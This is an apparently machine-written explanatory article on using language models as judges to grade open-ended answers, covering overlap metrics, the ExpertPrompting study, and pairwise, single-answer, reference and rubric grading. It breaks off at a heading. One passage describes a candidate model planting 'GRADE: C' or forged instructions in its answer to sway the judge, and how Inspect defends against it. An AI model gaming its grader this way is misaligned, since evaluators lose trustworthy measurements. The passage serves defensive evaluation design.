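# LM-as-a-Judge: Using Language Models to Grade Open-Ended Answers in Capability Evaluations

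## What is a language-model judge, and why do open-ended answers need one?

A language-model judge is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that grades another language model's answers. Researchers usually call the practice LLM-as-a-judge or LM-as-a-Judge (the extra L stands for "large"), a name that goes back to a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. Some call the judge a "grader" or "autograder". Judges do much of the marking in capability evaluations, which test what a model can do by giving it a fixed set of questions or tasks and scoring its answers according to a rule. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, describes automatic grading, often by a language model, as increasingly central to how organisations measure and compare AI systems.

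The model under test is the candidate model. It receives a question and writes an answer. The judge then receives a prompt containing the question, the answer and some grading instructions, and it returns a verdict, which may be "correct", a number of points, or the better of two answers. A program collects the verdicts and turns them into the score that people quote. Evaluators often add a reference answer to the judge's prompt, meaning an answer that they take as correct and that the judge can compare with the candidate's. They may also add a rubric, a list of criteria, often with points attached. (NAAIMES uses "rubric" more narrowly, for a set of scoring levels that domain experts helped to write.)

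Many evaluations don't need a judge. An evaluator can run a program the candidate model wrote to see whether it passes its tests, and software can check whether two algebraic expressions are equal. Grading is harder for open-ended questions, which the model answers in free text with no options to choose from.

### One question, three answers

*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The question is whether Nikola Tesla graduated from the university, and the reference answer is "no". The answer "He never graduated from the university" is clearly correct, but both standard automatic measures give it a score of zero.

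A longer reference answer does not solve this problem. Suppose the test writer had stored that whole sentence as the reference, and three candidate models gave the following replies.

| Answer | Right? | Exact match | Word F1 | BLEU | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He never graduated from the university | yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No, Tesla left without a degree | yes | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
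| He graduated from the university | no | 0 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Exact matching accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer, usually after a program has removed capitals, punctuation and articles. It therefore gives the paraphrase in the second row the same failing score as the false answer in the third.

The metrics in the other columns give partial credit for shared words, so here they score the false answer above the paraphrase instead of scoring the two the same. Word F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. The false answer has five words, all of them in the six-word reference, so it scores $2 \times 5 / (6 + 5) = 0.91$. The paraphrase shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0.

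*Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) describes BLEU, a measure from machine translation. BLEU calculates what fraction of the candidate's single words, word pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in a reference translation. It caps the count for each phrase so that repeating a matching phrase doesn't raise the score. It then multiplies the geometric mean of the four fractions by a penalty for being too short. For the false answer, the fractions are 5/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, and their geometric mean is 0.71. Multiplying this by the penalty, $e^{1 - 6/5}$ = 0.82, gives 0.58. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a similar family of measures for summaries, which count the words and word sequences that a machine's summary shares with summaries by people. ROUGE-2, in the last column, is the F1 formula applied to word pairs.

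Leaving out one "never" lowers any of these scores only slightly, although it reverses the meaning. Bulian and colleagues report a real example from computational complexity theory, in which the reference was "NP is not equal to co-NP" and the answer was "P is not equal to NP". The answer was wrong because it made a different claim, but its F1 was 0.84. They also asked people to compare model answers with references that did not match exactly, and the raters judged 55% of the pairs equivalent.

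Exact matching misgraded more answers once language models began to answer in full sentences. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) regraded by hand the answers of twelve systems to 301 short factual questions. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had an accuracy of 12.6% under exact matching and 71.4% under human grading. A version of InstructGPT with 64 worked examples in its prompt ranked second from last under exact matching but first under human grading.

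Overlap measures can still be useful. Papineni and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.96 between BLEU and human ratings of Chinese-to-English translations, the sort of task BLEU was built for. *CUS-QA* (2025), a test of local knowledge whose answers are full of proper names, which are hard to paraphrase, found that BLEU and ROUGE scores for whole systems still correlated above 0.85 with human judgements on text questions. But a measure can rank whole systems sensibly while misgrading many individual answers, and the language-model judges in that study did consistently better on individual answers.

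A judge adds knowledge of what the words mean. Kamalloo and colleagues also tried this, using a very simple prompt that contained the question, the reference answer, a candidate's answer, and the words "Is candidate correct?" In one example, the question asked what Beijing was previously called, the reference answer was "Peking", and the candidate's answer was "Jicheng". Both names are right, but no list of spelling rules would connect them. With InstructGPT as the judge, the ranking of the twelve systems came much closer to the human ranking (a rank correlation of 0.75, against 0.23 for exact matching).

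The same experiment showed that language-model judges can accept wrong answers that contain unsupported detail. InstructGPT gave 47 such answers and, as judge, accepted 30 of them; GPT-4, a stronger model, accepted 9. Kamalloo and colleagues reasonably concluded in 2023 that nothing could yet replace human graders. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and colleagues found in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that, when given a reference answer, recent models, including some small ones, agreed with human graders about as well as the human graders agreed with one another.

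### Multiple choice and open-ended questions

The other approach is to avoid free text by using a multiple-choice test, where the candidate model picks an option and a few lines of code can mark it. Chandak and colleagues trace the format to Frederick J. Kelly, who proposed it in 1916 as a quick and objective alternative to grading essays and later warned that such tests reward shortcuts.

Picking the right answer from a list is a different task from producing it, because a model can eliminate bad options or work backwards from each one. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions where guessing gives 50%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test where guessing gives 10%. A high score is therefore possible without the knowledge the test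 is about, although this result doesn't prove that candidate models use cues in the options when they do see the question.

Several groups have put the same questions in both formats. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked six chatbots 150 questions about the news: they got 86.9% right with options, and between 70.2% and 71.1% without, depending on which grader marked the free answers. Part of any such gap could come from a judge that is too strict, but *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found gaps of 12 to 39 points on calculation problems where the check was numerical, with an error of up to 20% allowed. (The widest gaps include questions with faulty answer keys.)

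Answer options do not always raise scores. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), five models scored 9.2 points higher with options on MMLU, an older academic test, but did better in free text on BBQ, a test of social bias. Readers often care about how models rank, and it is also unclear how much the format changes that. The ranking stayed the same in the news study, but Chandak and colleagues saw several models move up or down significantly.

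Evaluators also can't make a multiple-choice test open-ended just by deleting the options. Many questions make sense only with the options ("which of the following...") or have several good answers without them. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their questions for this reason. An open-ended test measures something closer to what people use language models for, but it needs more careful questions, and someone or something has to grade the answers.

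### Grading by people and by a model

People can grade open-ended answers, but they are slow. Human graders in the study by Chandak and colleagues spent more than a minute on each short answer, even with the reference answer in front of them. At that pace, 800 answers take over 13 hours. Longer work takes much longer to grade. In *GDPval* (2025), an evaluation built on real tasks from many occupations, professionals compared finished pieces of work and spent over an hour on each comparison on average.

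A judge costs very little by comparison. In *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025), grading one student's homework cost about ten US cents with one model and about a fifth of that with another. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) report that an average run with GPT-4.1 cost 16 dollars, including both writing the questions and the evaluation itself. Chandak and colleagues found that open-ended tests with a judge cost no more than multiple-choice tests, because the candidate models wrote longer answers when given options.

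Neither human graders nor language-model judges are perfectly consistent. Two people grading the same answer often disagree. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, the two graders differed on 202 of 1,490 answers (13.6%), even though the questions were short and factual. Panels of human graders also change from one evaluation to the next. A language-model judge can apply the same instructions to every model's answers over time, as long as the judge remains available. Companies do withdraw models, which is one reason to use an open-weight judge, a model that anyone can download and keep. Even if the judge stays the same, its verdicts may vary a little. NAAIMES warns that a model's outputs can differ between runs even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness, because of factors such as how a provider batches requests.

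Small changes in a judge's instructions can greatly increase its errors. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) used a computer-vision exam that two people had already graded for each of 570 students. The best of 171 combinations of model and prompt was off by 1.64 points out of 35 on average, while the two people differed from each other by 2.61. But when a short "strict grader" passage was added to the top of the prompt, fourteen of seventeen open-weight models went badly wrong, with average errors of at least 8 points, and three of them stopped grading altogether. Human graders are still needed even though a judge costs only ten cents per script, because a judge with a bad prompt repeats its mistake on every script. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators check a judge against human verdicts on a representative sample, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise treats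 human grading as the standard for calibrating model graders.

### Correctness and preference

An evaluator can ask a judge whether an answer is correct or which answer people would prefer. These are different measurements, although the same model can make either one with a slight change to the prompt.

Correctness is a matter of fact. Chandak and colleagues describe each question as having a set of correct answers, and the grader has to decide whether the candidate's answer belongs to it. The set may be large and hard to list, but it does not depend on what graders like. Preference evaluations instead measure which answers people choose. In GDPval, for example, experts ranked pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, and researchers trained an automated grader to compare work as the experts would.

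The correct answer is not always the one readers prefer. Kamalloo and colleagues asked InstructGPT who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975. It named Jack Nicholson and added convincing detail, but he won in 1976. A reader who did not check might well prefer that reply to one that gave only the correct name. A judge of correctness should fail the reply, but a judge of preference should favor it if the reader would.

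The distinction also affects how to interpret a disagreement between a judge and a person. If they disagree about whether an answer is correct, at least one of them is wrong, and it may be the person. In the astronomy course, the judges marked more harshly than the human grader, and the researchers checked the answers question by question and found that this was mostly because the human had missed real errors. If they disagree about a preference, it's possible that neither is wrong. GDPval's experts agreed with each other in 71% of cases, and its automated grader agreed with them in 66%. That would be a poor result for a judge marking arithmetic, but it is close to the agreement expected from a second expert when the judge is predicting professional preferences.

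Many rubrics mix the two. Anthropic's sample rubric for a customer-service agent includes whether the agent showed empathy, which depends on the reader's impression, and whether its reply was based on the company policy it had looked up, which a grader can check against a record of what the agent retrieved. A single total score doesn't show which of these the agent failed.

Judges, especially those that judge preference, are easy to confuse with reward models. Developers train a reward model to score answers, then use those scores to train another model. A judge in a capability evaluation is usually a general-purpose model that follows written grading instructions, often explains its verdict, and is used to measure the candidate model rather than train it.

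## What did Xu et al. do, and why is the pattern cited to them?

Several groups began grading answers with language models at about the same time. In an appendix, Majurski and Matuszek refer to the "LM-as-a-Judge (Xu et al., 2023) pattern" for large open-ended evaluations. The only 2023 paper in their bibliography with a first author named Xu is *ExpertPrompting* by Xu, Yang and colleagues, which describes how to get better answers from a model by telling it to answer as an expert. Xu et al. used a judge only to test whether this technique worked.

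Majurski and Matuszek repeatedly cite the same paper for the same purpose in their main text, usually next to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), the study that named the method. Elsewhere, researchers cite ExpertPrompting for the prompting technique. For example, *Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety and Usefulness of Large Language Models* by Do, Duong and colleagues (2024) extends it from one imagined expert to several. Other researchers named Xu published papers on text evaluation in 2023, so a mix-up is possible, but nothing in Majurski and Matuszek's paper confirms it.

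### What ExpertPrompting does

In this technique, a model first reads an instruction and writes a description of the person best suited to carry it out, following three examples that the researchers had revised by hand. For "Describe the structure of an atom", the description begins by telling the reader that they are a physicist specialized in atomic structure. A program then places the description in front of the instruction, and the model answers as that physicist. Some answers opened with phrases such as "As a physicist specializing in atomic structure". Xu and colleagues deleted these phrases, which also removed an obvious clue to which answers came from this technique.

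They ran this procedure with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on 52,000 instructions from Alpaca, an earlier Stanford chatbot project. They then trained a small open model, Meta's LLaMA 7B, on the answers and called the result ExpertLLaMA. They had no set of correct answers to compare with either the GPT-3.5 answers or ExpertLLaMA's, so they used GPT-4 to evaluate both.

### How GPT-4 graded the answers

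The prompt gave GPT-4 the question, then two answers labelled as Assistant 1's and Assistant 2's, then the grading instructions. GPT-4 had to consider each answer's helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail and give it an overall score from 1 to 10. It wrote the two scores on the first line and an explanation underneath.

That order matters because a language model writes its output from beginning to end. The explanation came after the scores, so it couldn't influence them and may only have justified scores already given. Zheng and colleagues later reversed the order in their standard prompt, asking for the explanation first.

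The prompt also told GPT-4 not to let the order of the answers affect its judgement, and Xu and colleagues shuffled the order at random as well. If a judge tends to favor whichever answer comes first, shuffling gives each method that advantage about half the time. The bias mostly cancels out over hundreds of comparisons, although individual verdicts can still be wrong.

In the first test, the researchers compared expert-prompted and plain answers to 500 sampled instructions. GPT-4 preferred the expert-prompted answer in 48.5% of cases and the plain one in 23%, and the remaining 28.5% were ties. Excluding ties, the expert-prompted answers won about 68% of roughly 350 comparisons, a margin too large for luck to be a plausible explanation. The reason for GPT-4's preference is less clear, because accuracy was only one of the four criteria behind each overall score.

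### What "96% of ChatGPT" means

The researchers tested ExpertLLaMA on 80 questions, and GPT-4 gave it about 96% of ChatGPT's score. The questions and the grading prompt came from LMSYS's blog post *Vicuna* (30 March 2023). LMSYS, a group of researchers from Berkeley and several other universities, had made the Vicuna chatbot by training LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

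The post shows how to calculate such a percentage. GPT-4 scored Vicuna's answers alongside those of one rival at a time, and LMSYS added up each side's scores over the 80 questions.

| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

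The post's headline, "90%* ChatGPT Quality", comes from the last row. But a share of points is a poor measure of how often one model's answers are as good as another's. GPT-4 scored Vicuna at least as high as ChatGPT on only 45% of the questions. LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained to chat, got 74% of Vicuna's total, although GPT-4 preferred Vicuna on more than 90% of the questions.

Vicuna's total also varied between 638 and 704 depending on the rival, although its answers stayed the same. GPT-4 apparently graded each answer partly by comparison with the one beside it. This wouldn't necessarily change the ranking of chatbots that were all compared with ChatGPT, but it makes "96%" hard to interpret as an amount of capability.

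A chatbot can also score well by learning the right style. Zheng and colleagues later found that training a small LLaMA model on about 3,000 conversations more than doubled the score GPT-4 gave it, but barely changed its result on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. ExpertLLaMA was trained on answers written by GPT-3.5, so it would probably sound like ChatGPT whether or not it could answer as many questions correctly.

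Both teams acknowledged that their evidence was weak. LMSYS put an asterisk in its headline, pointing to a note that called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", and warned in the post that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and math. Xu and colleagues wrote in their results section that the 96% figure "needs more rigorous validation", but their abstract gives the figure without that warning, as does the introduction to the paper by Do and colleagues.

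### Longer answers and no human check

Across all 52,000 instructions, the expert-prompted answers averaged 138 words, 28% more than the 108-word average for plain answers. Xu and colleagues took the extra length as a possible sign of thoroughness and pointed out that they had not asked for longer answers.

The instruction itself didn't request detail, but the descriptions of experts often came close to doing so. The physicist in the atom example can describe the properties of atoms "with precision and detail", and the environmental scientist in one of the three handwritten examples can provide "a detailed and comprehensive list". The grading prompt listed level of detail as one of its four criteria, so the technique encouraged detail and the judge had instructions to reward it. Some of that detail may well have been useful, but the result doesn't show how much was padding, and judges sometimes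 favor answers just because they are longer. The grading prompt included a warning about order but none about length, which Zheng and colleagues added in their version.

The two answers about the atom show how hard it can be to say which is better, and a physics teacher might reasonably choose either. The expert-prompted answer explains the forces that hold an atom together, while the plain one instead explains how many electrons the innermost shell can hold.

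Xu and colleagues did not report showing any of the answer pairs to people to check GPT-4's preference. A year later, Do and colleagues used ChatGPT to compare their own method with ExpertPrompting and found 93% agreement between ChatGPT and a human annotator. That supports their comparison, but it doesn't show that GPT-4's preference was reliable, because both the judge and the answers were different.

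The researchers also tried a fixed sentence that told the model to imagine it was an expert in the field and answer as professionally as possible. Those answers averaged 109 words, almost the same as the plain ones, so the long, tailored descriptions lengthened the answers, not the mere mention of expertise. But the paper gives no preference figures for answers of matched length, which would show whether GPT-4 was rewarding anything besides length.

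### The 2024 replication

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tested ExpertPrompting and several other well-known prompting techniques. They used six models and 150 questions from each of five reasoning benchmarks, choosing the questions by hand to avoid faulty ones. ExpertPrompting raised accuracy by about 1% on average (p = .21). If the technique had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five.

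The paper calls this a "significant improvement", but the authors almost certainly meant "no significant improvement". Researchers usually require a p-value below .05, and the authors conclude in the next sentence that they could not replicate the improvement. They also write that the original study evaluated answers by GPT-4, but GPT-3.5 wrote the answers and GPT-4 graded them.

The result rules out a large average gain on these benchmarks, but not a small one. A gain of 1 percentage point with the reported chi-squared value of 1.57 implies a standard error of about 0.8 points. If we treat the answers as independent, the data are consistent with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 2.5 points.

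This doesn't contradict the original result, because the two studies measured different things. The replication used questions with short, known answers. One of them asks which state, out of a list of options, has a lot of fiddle players and comes first alphabetically. Given an expert-style prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro worked through the options and chose Alaska. The right answer is Alabama, so the response earns nothing, however clear or detailed the explanation is. Vaugrante and colleagues extracted the final answer and checked it against the stored one, mostly with simple matching rules. (They called on GPT-4o when the rules could not decide, and double-checked results by hand, so this study also used a language-model judge, but only to decide whether two answers matched.)

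When the instruction is to describe an atom, by contrast, both answers can be correct and GPT-4 can still prefer one. A technique could therefore win most of the preference comparisons without improving accuracy, or even while slightly reducing it. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the studies they replicated used measures whose outcomes "cannot effectively be compared".

The prompts differed too. Their example of an ExpertPrompting prompt is two sentences long and tells the model that it simplifies complicated ideas and has shining common sense. It names no profession and is unrelated to fiddles or the alphabet. The original technique generated a new paragraph for each instruction, so a failure of the short, generic version is weaker evidence about the full one.

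The replication is good evidence against a popular reading of ExpertPrompting, which is that a model reasons better when it plays an expert. The published version, *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* by Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2025), covers more models and again found few significant differences for nearly all the techniques. But the original evidence was about which answers GPT-4 rated higher, and a test of reasoning can't confirm or refute that result.

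Other evidence on truthfulness is mixed. Do and colleagues tried ExpertPrompting on a free-text version of TruthfulQA, the test about common misconceptions, and trained a model to grade the answers. ChatGPT's share of true answers rose from 68% with a plain prompt to 81% with ExpertPrompting, and the share for Mistral 7B, a small open model, rose from 76% to 80%. On a second test, which counts invented names in a model's text, ExpertPrompting lowered the error rate for one set of prompts and raised it for the other, and which set improved differed between the two models.

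### Expert roles in a 2026 study

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the original claim more closely in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, using open-ended questions and a judge that scored each quality separately. They wrote 1,140 questions in six fields, including medicine, law and finance. GPT-4o mini answered each question once with no role, once with a generic expert role, and twice with a role that a program picked from a library of 38, using a different method each time. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not told which prompt had produced each answer, gave separate marks out of five for accuracy, depth of expertise, relevance, safety, clarity, and whether time-sensitive information was right.

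Plain prompting averaged 4.39, almost the same as the best expert condition at 4.38. That expert condition scored higher on depth (3.92 versus 3.64) but lower on clarity (4.55 versus 4.90) and very slightly lower on accuracy (4.01 versus 4.05). Roles helped a little when people wanted advice, such as what to do about chest pain, but hurt when they wanted an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation. Answers with a role from the library were also substantially longer than plain ones.

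These marks suggest one reason why GPT-4 favored expert answers so clearly in 2023. The Vicuna prompt's criteria included detail but not clarity. Of the marks given here, those for accuracy, relevance and depth come closest to the prompt's criteria. If we average only those three for the same answers, all three expert conditions score higher than plain prompting, with 4.20 to 4.24 against 4.15.

This is only suggestive, because the judge and the answering model were both different and the roles came from a library. Xiao and colleagues also warn that their judge may be biased toward length, structure or professional vocabulary, and they did not compare it with human graders. Still, their study is the most direct evidence of how an expert role affects open-ended answers, and it suggests that the role changes style much more than it adds knowledge.

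### Who deserves the credit?

Xu and colleagues credited the grading prompt in ExpertPrompting to the Vicuna team at LMSYS, whose post had appeared about two months earlier and two weeks after the release of GPT-4. Chatbots had become good enough that people struggled to tell their answers apart on older test questions, so the team asked GPT-4 to write harder questions and then grade the answers. The team described this as a proposed framework that was "not yet a rigorous or mature approach".

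Other researchers were working on similar ideas that spring. Cheng-Han Chiang (not Wei-Lin Chiang of the Vicuna team) and Hung-yi Lee asked in a paper's title whether large language models could be an alternative to human evaluations. Majurski and Matuszek summarize their answer as yes, with a strong correlation between model and human ratings of text quality. In G-Eval, Yang Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to evaluate machine-written text, aiming for closer agreement with people. Kamalloo and colleagues' experiments with models as judges of factual answers, described in the previous section, also appeared in 2023.

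In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the Vicuna blog post, released a paper they describe as an extended version of it. They named the approach "LLM-as-a-judge", distinguished its main forms, and compared judges' verdicts with thousands of human votes. They listed ten other works that had tried the approach, including OpenAI's Evals software, but argued that no one had studied it systematically.

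ExpertPrompting is not on that list or elsewhere in their references, although the list includes papers published a few days later. The omission is understandable, since ExpertPrompting was one of many papers that used GPT-4 as a grader that spring, and Xu et al. did not claim to have invented or tested the method. Their contribution was the prompting technique, along with the sensible precaution of shuffling the answers.

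The citation is also a poor fit for Majurski and Matuszek's kind of grading. Their judge checks whether a single answer matches a reference answer, whereas Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two answers without a reference. The LMSYS post is a better citation for the early form of the chatbot comparison, and Zheng and colleagues is a better one for the method in general, including grading with a reference answer.

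## How does a judge turn an answer into a score?

The grading program follows the same steps whether the judge compares two answers or checks one answer against a reference. It fills in a prompt, sends it to the judge, looks for a verdict in the reply, and combines the verdicts into a score.

Suppose an evaluator asks why summer is warmer than winter, and a candidate model answers:

> Earth's axis is tilted, so for part of the year your half of the planet leans toward the Sun and has summer. Six months later it leans away, which is why Australia has its summer in December. The lean also brings your half much closer to the Sun, and the extra heat comes from that.

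The first two sentences are correct. The third is a common mistake. The tilt changes a hemisphere's distance from the Sun by only a few thousand kilometres out of 150 million, and summer is warmer because sunlight arrives more directly and the days are longer. How much a grader counts that mistake against the answer depends a lot on the grading format.

### One grading call, step by step

Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework made by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *Model Grading* describes the framework's built-in grader for open-ended answers. The grader's prompt contains the question, the candidate's answer, a criterion, and instructions for how the judge should reply. The criterion can be a reference answer or a description of what a correct answer needs. Here, it might require the answer to explain that summer is warm because sunlight is more direct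 and days are longer.

The R function *scorer_model* copies the wording of an earlier version of this prompt. Its prompt contains the three pieces of text and instructions to decide whether the submitted answer meets the criterion. The judge must explain its reasoning before ending with `GRADE: C` for correct or `GRADE: I` for incorrect.

The candidate model writes part of the judge's prompt, so it could try to influence its own grade. Its answer might include "GRADE: C", or text that looks like the end of the answer followed by new instructions. Inspect now puts a random eight-character code on the markers around each piece of text and tells the judge to treat any marker without the code as part of the answer. The candidate can't forge the code because Inspect generates it after the candidate has finished writing.

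A short program then searches the judge's reply for the grade. It takes the last one it finds, so it ignores any grade the judge mentions earlier while reasoning. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, instead tries six extraction rules in order of priority. UK AISI's *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, a test of short factual questions, has the judge fill in a structured form by default, which avoids searching through prose.

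Sometimes a judge's reply contains no verdict to extract. When Zheng and colleagues tested judges in 2023, GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model broke the required format in 1% to 4% of cases, and GPT-4 never did. Newer judges can also run out of tokens (words or pieces of words) before they reach a verdict. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports training a judge that scored 88.3 on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Limiting its replies to 4,096 tokens lowered the score to 83.7 because some replies ended before the verdict.

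If Inspect can't parse the judge's verdict, it marks the answer as unscored and leaves it out of the average, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*. It doesn't query the judge again. However, if the candidate model breaks a required answer format, its answer counts as wrong. UK AISI treats the judge as a measuring instrument, so a failure to get a verdict isn't evidence about the candidate.

Excluding answers without a readable verdict is reasonable if the failures are random, but long or confusing answers may cause more of them. Suppose a judge accepts 60 of 100 answers, rejects 30, and gives no readable verdict on 10. Inspect would report 60/90, or 67%, although readable verdicts on all 100 could have given anything from 60% to 70%. Evaluators should also report the number of unscored answers. Even that number can miss some failures. If the candidate answers a question twice and the judge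 accepts one answer but gives no readable verdict on the other, Inspect's default averaging counts the question as fully correct and fully scored.

If the evaluator doesn't choose a judge, Inspect has the candidate model grade its own answers, although a setting can prevent this. By default, the judge also runs at its provider's usual temperature, which is often above zero, so borderline grades can change from run to run. UK AISI recommends setting the temperature to zero where the model accepts it, and repeating runs to see how much the grades vary.

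Evaluators can save money by trying cheaper checks before calling the judge. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* describes a "cascade" that might start with exact matching and call the judge only if that fails. This works only if the earlier checks never accept a wrong answer. A check for the word "tilted" would accept the answer about summer, despite the mistake at the end, without calling the judge.

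### Pairwise comparison

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The standard prompt from Zheng and colleagues tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It warns against favoring an answer because of its position, length or the assistant's name. The judge gives a short explanation and then answers A, B, or C for a tie.

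Comparing two answers shows which is better, but not whether either one is good. The answer about summer should beat one claiming that the Sun burns hotter in July and lose to one that explains the angle of sunlight.

Comparing every pair of $n$ models requires $n(n-1)/2$ pairings, which is 15 for 6 models and 4,950 for 100. With 80 questions, 6 models require 1,200 comparisons. Evaluators often show the judge each pair in both orders, since swapping two answers can change the verdict, and this doubles the number of calls to 2,400. Verdicts are least stable when the two answers are close in quality. Comparing every model with a single baseline takes far fewer comparisons, but the results then depend on the choice of baseline.

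### Single-answer grading

In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer at a time, for example from 1 to 10. Grading the same 6 models on the same 80 questions takes only 480 calls, and adding another model doesn't require comparing it with the old ones.

The prompt does not define what a 6 means. Zheng and colleagues expected single-answer scores to miss small differences between answers and to change more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changed. They also converted GPT-4's single-answer scores into wins, losses and ties and compared them with its pairwise verdicts. The two formats agreed 70% of the time on first-turn answers, but 97% of the time when both picked a winner. They rarely picked opposite winners, but often disagreed about whether the answers were tied.

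Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, tried to get more information out of each score. They noticed that judges tended to give the same number over and over, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and usually gave whole numbers even when asked for decimals. This produced many ties. But a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token before it writes one, so G-Eval averages all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

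$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i) \times s_i$$

For the answer about summer, a judge might give a probability of 0.5 to a score of 6, 0.3 to a 7 and 0.2 to a 4. The weighted score is $0.5 \times 6 + 0.3 \times 7 + 0.2 \times 4 = 5.9$. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so Liu and colleagues asked it for each score 20 times and used the frequency of each result as its probability.

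The weighting helped GPT-3.5 more than GPT-4. On a set of news summaries, it raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. (A different correlation measure fell for GPT-4, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the way it handles ties.)

Stronger evidence came later from *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), which found that the weighted average beat the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons across four judges. When GPT-4o scored answers separately from 1 to 9, its most likely scores were tied for 17% of pairs. The weighted average picked the better answer in 72% of those ties, so the judge's probabilities often reflected a difference in quality that its most likely scores did not. A finer scale of 1 to 99 didn't reduce the ties, which became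 slightly more common.

Researchers still use the method. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies it to the scores from 0 to 100 that GPT-4o gives answers for safety and coherence.

### Grading against a reference answer

In reference-based grading, the judge also sees a reference answer. It usually only has to decide whether the candidate's answer matches, so the score measures correctness as the reference defines it. This takes one judge call per answer, plus the work of writing and checking the references.

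The format is most stable when the reference is short and there is only one right answer, and less stable when an answer is partly right. If the reference for the summer question is "the tilt of Earth's axis", a judge could easily accept the candidate's answer. If the reference also mentions direct sunlight and longer days, the judge should probably reject it. Inspect has an optional third grade, P for partially correct, worth half a point by default. If the evaluator hasn't turned this option on and the judge gives a P anyway, Inspect leaves the answer unscored.

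Evaluators can combine reference answers with other formats. Zheng and colleagues added a reference answer to the pairwise prompt for math questions, and *SLMJury* gives the judge a full worked solution if one is available and just the final answer otherwise.

### Rubric grading

A rubric breaks the grade into separate criteria. The judge decides whether the answer meets each one, and a program adds up the points. Criteria with negative points penalize mistakes. The usual score is the number of points earned divided by the most an answer could earn:

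$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k w_k m_k}{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the number of points for criterion $k$, and $m_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. A rubric for the summer question could look like this.

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the tilt of Earth's axis as the cause | +5 | yes |
| Explains that sunlight is more direct or days are longer | +3 | no |
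| Notes that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons | +2 | yes |
| Claims that summer is warmer because the Sun is closer | −4 | yes |

The answer earns $5 + 2 - 4 = 3$ points out of a possible 10, so it scores 0.30. An answer that met only the last criterion would score −0.40, and the evaluator would have to decide whether to keep the negative score or raise it to zero.

Rubric grading measures how well an answer covers what the rubric's author thought was important. It takes a lot of work, because someone has to write criteria for every question. Checking the criteria one at a time also takes four calls here instead of one. The score is unstable mainly because of the most heavily weighted criteria. If the judge's verdict on the first one flipped, the score would fall from 0.30 to −0.20.

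### One answer, four results

The table shows how a reasonable judge could grade the same answer in each format. The verdicts are illustrative and did not come from a real model.

| Format | What else the judge sees | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | A rival answer that says the Sun burns hotter in summer | The candidate's answer is better | A win |
| Single-answer grading | General criteria and a scale of 1 to 10 | Clear and mostly right, with one serious error | 6 out of 10 |
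| Reference answer | "The tilt brings more direct sunlight and longer days" | Incorrect, because it gives a different reason for the heat | 0 |
| Rubric | The four criteria above | Meets the first, third and fourth | 0.30 |

All four verdicts are defensible, but only the rubric shows exactly what went wrong. A model that often made this kind of mistake could win most comparisons against weak models and still have an accuracy near zero.

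### Combining verdicts into a benchmark score

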